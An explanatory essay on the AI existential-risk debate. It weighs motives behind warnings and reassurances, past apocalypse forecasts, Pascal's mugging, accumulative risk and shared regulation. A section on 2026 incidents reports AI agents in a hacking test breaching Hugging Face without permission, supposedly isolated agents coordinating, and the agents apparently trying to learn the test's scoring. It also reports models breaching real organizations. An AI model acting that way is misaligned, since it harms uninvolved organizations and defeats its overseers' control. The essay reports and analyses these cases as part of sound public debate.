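In their example, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Alice gave him an A. Then he learns that Alice gives everyone an A, so the grade is no evidence that Bob is a good student. If Alice instead gave an A to every good student and half of the rest, the grade would still be some evidence, though less than Carlos had thought.

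The rule applies to one justification at a time. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine that a random cosmic event gave Gabby, as a child, an unshakable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and that she later sees plenty of them. Although the belief has a ridiculous origin and would have persisted whatever she saw, seeing the apples justifies it. Similarly, someone may have started worrying about AI for the thrill of it and since found good reasons to worry.

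To debunk the warnings, then, a critic has to show that people would have given them about as often if AI were harmless. Evidence that some believers are comfortable doesn't show this. Hinton's and Bengio's histories count somewhat against the idea, because both spent decades building AI before they warned about it, and a lifelong taste for apocalypse doesn't easily explain the change. Such a taste might explain Yudkowsky's move from hope to dread, since a good Singularity and a bad one are both grand stories about the end of the world as we know it.

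### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and then experts warn about it. They warn with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, because experts sometimes make mistakes.

Of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be real, and the experts would warn about 50 of them. They would also warn about 90 of the 900 imaginary ones. Since 50 of their 140 warnings would be correct, a warning should raise our estimate of the probability that a danger is real from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

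Suppose the experts find such warnings comforting to give, so they warn about imaginary dangers with probability 0.4. They still warn about 50 real dangers, but now also about 360 imaginary ones, so a warning raises our estimate only to about 12 percent (50/410). The critic is right that the motive matters a great deal, because it makes the warning much weaker evidence. But it gives us no reason to lower our estimate below the original 10 percent.

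This is a little unfair to the experts, because people who enjoy warning would presumably also warn about more of the real dangers. Suppose comfort makes them speak up in a third of the cases where they would otherwise have kept quiet. They would then warn about 360 imaginary dangers, as before, but about 67 real ones, and the estimate would rise to about 16 percent. Under Bourget and Mendelovici's rule, the warning is fully debunked only if the experts warn equally often whether the danger is real or imaginary.

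Then someone runs a technical test of the danger, and the result is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The experts' feelings don't affect the result. The last column of the table shows how the result changes each estimate.

| Why the experts warn | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Estimate after the warning | Estimate after the test as well |
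|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 69% |
| Comfort adds false warnings only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% | 36% |
| Comfort adds true and false warnings | 0.67 | 0.4 | 16% | 43% |
| They warn equally often either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 31% |

The test multiplies the odds by four in every row, where the odds are the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't. The final estimates differ because the warnings differ in value as evidence. Even when the warning is worthless, the test triples the original estimate.

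A critic can question whether a test is independent of the testers' motives. Scott Alexander argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that if someone is deliberately looking for reasons why Russia will win a war, hearing from them that it has good tanks should hardly change your mind, since they were bound to find something. Similarly, if researchers try a great many situations until an AI system attempts blackmail in one, that result may be almost as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. A critic can examine the evidence, rather than the researchers' state of mind, by finding out how many situations they tried and having someone with different hopes repeat the test.

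The starting estimate matters even more. Someone who starts by giving the danger a 0.1 percent chance should raise that to only about 0.5 percent after an honest warning. People who disagree about AI doom often start with very different estimates, and they can't work out the right starting estimate from a theory of anyone's motives.

### Who gains from saying it's fine?

People can also have comfortable reasons for dismissing a danger. An executive who thinks AI is safe can go on selling it with a clear conscience, and a parent who thinks so sleeps better. Dismissing the danger has often been safer for one's reputation, too. According to The Deep Dish, the people who warned about an intelligence explosion were ignored or ridiculed for decades.

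Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, warns readers that "we have every incentive to disbelieve" Yudkowsky and Soares. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) makes a similar remark about the Doomsday Argument, which tries to estimate how long humanity will last by assuming that we were born at no special point in its history. People are biased against conclusions they don't want, and extinction is among the least welcome.

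The same goes for some of the people who have examined the case for doom most closely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *unfalsifiable stories of doom* by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Anyone in that position has a strong motive to conclude that it won't. But dismissing their case because of that motive would be Bulverism. They also complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for outsiders to answer, and their jobs don't affect whether that complaint is true.

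A motive to reassure weakens reassurance as evidence, just as a motive to raise alarm weakens a warning. Suppose, reversing the invented example, that we again start from 10 percent and that experts reassure us with probability 0.5 when a danger is imaginary and 0.1 when it is real. Their reassurance should lower our estimate to about 2 percent. If profit or embarrassment makes them reassure us about real dangers with probability 0.4, their reassurance should lower the estimate only to about 8 percent.

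The motives for believing in AI doom and for dismissing it don't simply cancel out, because they affect different people to different degrees. A warning is more credible from someone who loses by giving it, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up equity in Anthropic. Reassurance is also more credible from a former believer. Motives are less useful for judging a whole side. Alexander points out that for any bias toward worrying too much, someone can propose an opposite bias toward ignoring frightening or expensive problems, and that deciding which bias to correct for is as hard as the original question.

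People are also quicker to see such biases in others. In one of five experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, participants were more skeptical of scientific explanations for their own beliefs when the explanations involved a mind working abnormally, but less skeptical of such explanations for beliefs they opposed. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it suggests that a reader who finds the comfort theory obviously true of "doomers" has reason to ask whether a similar theory about skeptics would seem as obvious.

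### A century of canceled apocalypses

Another argument concerns earlier believers in technological doom. In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor traces popular fears that technology was about to destroy civilization and finds none during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first such fear to become popular came after the First World War, when thinkers across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilization. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through attacks from the air.

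After the Second World War, people feared that nuclear explosions would end civilization, then that fallout would poison the whole earth, then that smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter". They also feared overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. Landau-Taylor thinks each fear went through a similar cycle. Careful thinkers describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and popularizers say it will happen within a decade or two. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

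By a rough count, that makes eight failed predictions of apocalypse before AI. If such forecasts came true half the time, independently of one another, the chance of eight failures would be about 0.4 percent. If they came true one time in ten, it would be about 43 percent, and if one time in a hundred, about 92 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence that forecasts of technological doom are not usually right, but only weak evidence about whether they are right 10 percent of the time or 1 percent, a difference that is very important for AI.

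Some of the eight also look less like failures when examined closely. Landau-Taylor says that pollution turned out to be manageable, but he also says that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A warning that helps to fix the problem shouldn't count as a false alarm. The nuclear forecasts were mostly about what would happen in a nuclear war, which hasn't occurred, and the climate is still warming.

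Baldwin's forecast shows how much depends on which past cases one compares AI with. Landau-Taylor counts the interwar fears as mistaken because civilization survived, but Alexander lists the Second World War among the mass deaths that people predicted correctly. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the war killed about seven percent of Europe's population. If forecasts of AI doom are wrong only in the way Baldwin's was, AI could still kill a great many people.

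Alexander was replying to people who argue that past fears of overpopulation, or even of coffee, came to nothing, so fear of AI will too. He points to dangers such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, which people took too lightly until great harm had been done. He says that anyone using past panics as a guide would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. Landau-Taylor collected famous predictions of collapse, a list that excludes tobacco by design. A fairer comparison class would be specialists' warnings about technologies in their own field, including warnings of smaller disasters, which we could check for both hits and misses.

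### Near misses and missing survivors

A list of disasters that didn't happen leaves out how close some of them came. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and later accounts credit Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, with talking him out of it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Someone who estimated in 1950 that there was a one in three chance of nuclear war by the end of the century was not obviously wrong. But someone stopped the disaster each time, which may mean that such systems are safer than they look.

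Every extinction forecast that anyone has been able to check has failed, but that would be true however good the forecasters were, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom showed in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) how this can distort estimates of natural risks such as supervolcanoes. Imagine 100 planets, each with a 50 percent chance of an enormous eruption that its inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Fifty planets have no eruption. Of the other fifty, only five still have inhabitants. Among the 55 inhabited planets, five, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who judged the risk from their planets' histories would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The more lethal the event, the larger the error, and if an event certainly kills everyone, the historical record can't be used to estimate its risk.

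In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem. If natural catastrophes that destroy planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. Earth formed fairly late, so they calculated that these catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. This limit covers disasters that strike a planet from outside, so it does not apply to anything the planet's inhabitants might build.

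Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record isn't biased in this way. He considers events that each have a 10 percent chance of permanently ending life on Earth. Surviving observers will tend to see fewer of these in their past than the true rate implies. But if the rate were high, life would probably not have survived so long, so our survival is evidence that the rate is low. Thomas finds that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

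We can judge the failed prophecies without settling this dispute. Most of Landau-Taylor's eight predicted a collapse that some people would have survived and noticed, so defenders of AI doom can't dismiss the whole record by arguing that nobody would be left to observe a prophecy that came true. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so on either view our long survival is very weak evidence about what one would do.

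The record of a particular forecaster can be more informative. Shariatmadari reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a good reason to give his dates less weight, though it has no bearing on Hinton's. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, who forecast mass starvation in the 1970s and later admitted only to getting the dates wrong. It repeats a question from Stewart Brand, a former Ehrlich supporter, about how many years must pass without the world ending before a prophet admits that his reason was wrong. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky now deliberately avoids giving dates. He may be honestly admitting what he doesn't know, but this also means he can't fail in the same way again, and it leaves Brand's question unanswered.

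## How do researchers argue that future risk deserves attention alongside present harms?

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe seldom ask anyone to stop working on present harms. They argue that society should also prepare for a catastrophe, even though it may never happen, because the loss would be enormous, present harms could develop into one, some of the same laws would help with both, and those laws take years to pass.

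### How likely does a disaster have to be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks *Nature* overlooked this rule when it told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Likewise, Price says, wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be so harmful that anyone who wants to dismiss it should carry the heavier burden of proof.

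His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned that cold weather might make them fail. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but when the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

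Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 deaths on average, which is lenient compared with NASA's target for *Challenger* of 0.00007 deaths per launch. To match that average for all of humanity, we would have to worry about a risk of one in a hundred trillion.

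Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and this gives critics their best reply. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, people can justify almost any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. As *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, one flaw in the wager is that many religions promise eternal bliss to their believers. Arguments from imagined disasters have the same flaw. One person can say that superintelligence will destroy us, and another that an asteroid will destroy us unless we build superintelligence to deflect it. The stakes are the same, so we can choose between the two stories only by asking which is more likely.

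Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general and says any practical answer has to rely on experts. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. Yoshua Bengio made the same reply in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm, and said 5 percent is "not Pascal's wager territory".

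This is right if the 5 percent estimate is informative. Bengio trusts such figures to some extent, much as he would economists' combined long-term predictions, but says they aren't enough to determine policy alone. A critic can reasonably trust them less, since AI researchers have no past extinctions to learn from. But the critic would have to discount them a great deal to get below Price's limit. Dividing 5 percent by a thousand still leaves a risk of 1 in 20,000.

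A better objection is that Price mostly argues against dismissing the risk, and while he is convincing on that point, his argument is much less help in deciding how strict the law should be. In his own examples, the burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Studying an imaginary danger wastes some researchers' time, so the bar for studying a possible danger should be very low. Banning frontier AI for 30 years over an imaginary danger could lead to a great many deaths if AI would have cured diseases, so the bar for a ban should be higher.

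Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, draw on ordinary risk management, in which an organization that recognizes a risk can tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. They tentatively class runaway AI as a risk of low likelihood and very high impact, and biased systems as a risk of extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They warn against overlooking real dangers and also against imagining false ones, since the cost of preventing an exaggerated risk can exceed the harm it would have done.

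In April 2026, Bengio shared a stage in Montreal with the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow and insisted several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to act. Doctorow objects that this resembles Pascal's wager. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, on his site Pluralistic, he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike machine, and Sam Altman says it will take another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. If that failed, Doctorow argues, people could still try Elon Musk's idea of enclosing the sun to capture all its energy, and then move on to other suns.

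This question works well against people who keep asking for money to build the machine, but Bengio was asking for protection from it. A version of the question also applies to him, because people who want money to prevent a catastrophe should be able to say what would persuade them to stop. Good answers might be a decade without progress in AI's general abilities, or a method of controlling AI that skeptical outsiders had tried hard to break and couldn't. Bengio nearly gives the second answer when he complains that nobody can demonstrate a satisfactory way to control even current general-purpose systems.

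### From angry posts to a worse pandemic

Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still believe that AI makes a catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to deal with one, even if it is not an existential risk itself. A war between great powers, for example, might not end civilization, but it could lead governments to develop or use weapons that would.

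In one of their examples, a social network that sells advertising earns more money when people spend more time on it, so it uses AI to choose posts that hold their attention. Posts that make people angry do this well, and many of them are false. The AI also learns to show people more of what they already agree with, and opposing groups drift further apart. Trust in government and public health officials falls. When a dangerous new virus appears, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines, and more people die than otherwise would have.

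The first part of this chain is a familiar present harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the vaccine conspiracy theories that spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence for the later part. The final step, from a worse pandemic to one that humanity never recovers from, is conjecture. A risk factor also matters more when the original risk is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a pandemic this century is 1 in 1,000 and that misinformation raises it by a fifth. Misinformation then adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is small but 2,000 times Price's limit.

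Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out ways AI might reduce existential risk, so they can't say whether AI's overall effect is good or bad. An AI that helped design a vaccine quickly could more than make up for one that spread rumors about it. They tentatively judge that rivalry between states matters most, because it affects five of their six sources of risk, but they call such comparisons "speculative at best". Their example also suggests remedies that have little to do with AI. They cite Ord's observation that the United Nations' Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

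In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual story, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, *decisive* risk. In *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout after a very hard month, but people no longer trust each other or their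 governments enough to cooperate. Riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity ending. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached nearly every country, and most recovered. She also mentions a weaker version of her theory, in which present harms accumulate into a catastrophe that falls short of an existential one. That version is easier to believe, and such a catastrophe would be reason enough to act.

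Another objection is that almost any bad event involving AI could count as a step toward such a collapse, so it is hard to see what would disprove the theory. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and wants researchers to run simulations and look for early signs that a system is near its breaking point. Until someone does this successfully, her scenario describes how the harms might combine but not how likely that is.

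People who work on present harms may also dislike being told that those harms matter because they could lead to extinction. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty facial recognition is a serious injustice even if it never destabilizes anything. Kasirzadeh says her scenario covers only social harms that could affect whole systems. If legislators accepted only her reason for acting, they might do a lot about misinformation and nothing about wrongful arrests. Work on present harms therefore needs its own justification, and the argument from common causes gives an additional reason to address some of them.

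Her distinction improves on the usual division between present harms and existential risk. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark in a 2023 interview that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If accumulative risk is real, some of the harms that concern Gebru also contribute to the existential risk that concerns Hinton.

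### Laws that serve both

People can support the same law for different reasons, which legal scholars call an "incompletely theorized agreement". The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, because its supporters disagreed deeply about religion and politics and would never have agreed on where human rights come from. Sætra and Danaher cite Stix and Maas's suggestion that the rival groups in AI could reach this kind of agreement in a few areas, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

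Audits are probably the easiest case, because outside auditors need the same access to a system, its records and its developers whether they are checking for discrimination or dangerous capabilities. Once a legislature grants this access for one purpose, granting it for the other is easier.

Similarly, if companies had to report serious incidents to a public body, investigators could learn from both wrongful arrests and cases where AI systems ignored instructions. Small failures are also the best source of information about large ones, as in aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

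Liability is more useful against present harms than against extinction. Sætra and Danaher note that liability laws compensate victims and discourage risky behavior, which helps when a lender's software discriminates or a company's AI damages a hospital's records. But no court will award damages after human extinction, and because a company can't lose more than it owns, it would lose little more by killing a billion people than by killing a million. Liability can discourage small accidents that might lead to worse ones, but it isn't enough to prevent the worst.

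Other policies mainly address either present harms or future risk. An international limit on training the most powerful models would do almost nothing for someone who has been denied a loan by an existing system, and requiring employers to explain automated firings would do almost nothing to stop a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction between types of existential risk. She thinks decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, while accumulative risk calls for many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government could do both, but it would need different staff and powers for each.

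Reducing present harms and preventing future ones conflict in a few cases, such as the open release of AI models. Bengio thinks open release may do more good than harm for now, but points out that a developer can't repair a dangerous model once everyone has a copy. The two sides can't resolve this by agreeing on a law and setting aside their reasons for it, because they want different laws.

Some critics refuse to work with people who warn of existential risk, even where both groups would support the same laws. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender's view that these people are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, because they are powerful latecomers who ignore the long-standing work of AI's critics. Gebru and Émile Torres link the existential-risk outlook to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher admit that critics with these views are unlikely to fill in a chart of risks with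 the other side.

Politicians may be more open to the kind of alliance Bender rejects. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has warned of both job losses and existential risk from AI. A warehouse worker doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to want the same restrictions on AI companies as Hinton, and a senator needs votes from people with either concern. But Bender's objection has a practical side, because a bill that both groups support can still neglect present harms. If only people worried about bioweapons write the rules for audits, auditors may never look for discrimination. Researchers on present harms would be wise to join such an alliance only if the bill names the harms they care about.

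Bengio thinks the quarrel between people worried about future risks and people worried about present harms mainly helps the industry. People have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would leave no attention for human rights. He replies that we don't normally ask campaigners to stop discussing climate change because children are being exploited, or to stop discussing its long-term effects because people need to adapt now. He says both groups want governments to regulate AI, and that those who oppose regulation often have a financial interest in building it faster. The two groups do seem to agree about audits, but his argument doesn't address the cases where they want different things.

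### Starting before the danger is clear

Bengio's strongest argument is that if governments wait until the danger from AI is obvious, they may not have time to respond. Nobody knows when developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as good as human experts at practically any mental task. New laws, regulators and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to establish.

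The EU's AI Act is an example of the delay. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and after this year's postponement, some of its duties for high-risk systems won't apply until August 2028, more than seven years later. If a law on superintelligence took as long, and the first unmistakable warning came three years before the danger, waiting for that warning before proposing the law would leave people unprotected for four years.

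The argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. Bengio accepts that progress could stall and AGI could take decades, but he asks whether anyone can be certain it won't come soon. He notes that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, expected systems with its abilities to be decades away.

Critics can answer that laws written too early may regulate the wrong thing. The AI Act partly supports this objection, because the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. But they could do so fairly quickly because a bill already existed. Bengio proposes laws that set broad principles and let a regulator work out the details as the technology changes, citing the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model. This would help, but it would also give a good deal of power to a regulator that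 companies will lobby.

In reply to Bengio, Doctorow argues that limited liability corporations are artificial life-forms that have already escaped human control, corrupted public knowledge and taken over governments. Bengio runs LawZero, which aims to produce safe, open and auditable AI as an international public good. Doctorow also wants international public goods, but he proposes starting with free, auditable software to replace the American platforms that other countries depend on. He promises to help Bengio fight the "evil god" afterward if it is still on the horizon.

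Doctorow's offer of help may also remove the later danger, because companies that lost their power might no longer be able to build a superintelligence. But if defeating them takes 20 years and somebody builds one in five years, his help will come too late. His plan works only if he is right that current methods won't lead to intelligence, and Bengio addresses his argument to people who aren't sure of that.

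### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI said in its technical report that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August from its own investigation that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

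The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April.

These cases make it harder to call loss of control "speculative". Large numbers of agents exceeded their instructions and acted against real organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. Before this, critics could say that AI systems had exceeded their instructions only in laboratory situations that researchers had contrived. OpenAI, which developed the agents, also didn't notice in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

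These incidents are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. OpenAI's agents were doing a hacking exercise and hacked the wrong target, and by METR's account their aim was narrow. To threaten humanity, a system would also have to stay beyond its developers' control for a long time, acquire the means to harm people everywhere, and pursue some goal that led it to use them. Nothing in these reports shows a system doing all of that. We also can't calculate how often agents misbehave from these reports, because they leave out the many tests in which nothing happened.

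We would expect such incidents whether AI were heading for catastrophe or would keep causing expensive accidents that people manage to contain. They are therefore strong evidence against the view that AI systems always do what their makers intend, but they don't help much in judging which of these two futures is more likely.

The break-ins are also present harms. A critic of the industry can fairly say that a company is careless if its test spills over into someone else's network, and that holding it responsible requires no theory of superintelligence. Someone worried about loss of control can agree and still be alarmed that 700 agents joined in. Both have reason to want the incident to be reported, outsiders to investigate it, and the company to pay for the damage.

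### Who has changed their mind?

Bengio, the best-known convert, says in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, that he knew some of the arguments about AI safety from books and conversations but hadn't taken them seriously. Then ChatGPT made him realize that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. His love for them explains why he looked again at arguments he had neglected. It isn't evidence about AI, but the speed of progress is.

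People change their minds in both directions. The Deep Dish's writer, for example, stopped fearing AI doom.

Doctorow's view has hardly changed. In *The real AI fight*, published in November 2023, he said that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, agreed about "something genuinely stupid". In 2026 he still thinks that AI isn't intelligent and that current statistical methods won't make it so. He worries instead that salesmen will persuade bosses to replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs. If the investment boom then collapses, he expects the AI to disappear too, after the people who knew how to do the work have scattered.

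These worries about present harms are serious, and they don't depend on Doctorow's view of intelligence. That view is a weaker reason to dismiss loss of control. Bengio argues that it doesn't matter whether an AI has "true" intelligence, because the danger comes from its abilities and goals. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in whether or not the agents involved understood anything. Doctorow published his post in April, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents, so it would be unfair to say he ignored them.

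Doctorow's new book on AI came out on June 23, also before the disclosures. A longtime admirer who had just taken a course on AI safety reviewed it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*. "Reverse centaur" is Doctorow's term for a worker who has to serve a machine rather than being helped by it. The reviewer objects to Doctorow's cynicism about the AI safety movement but wants the movement to adopt his concern for workers, which is roughly the reverse of his offer to Bengio.

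Other critics have never denied that AI poses long-term risks. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems. The organization says it takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, but thinks that extreme ideas like "superintelligence" make for poor analysis and get in the way of governing AI effectively. AlgorithmWatch could support an audit law alongside Bengio without changing its position, but it would be much harder to persuade it to support a treaty aimed solely at preventing superintelligence.
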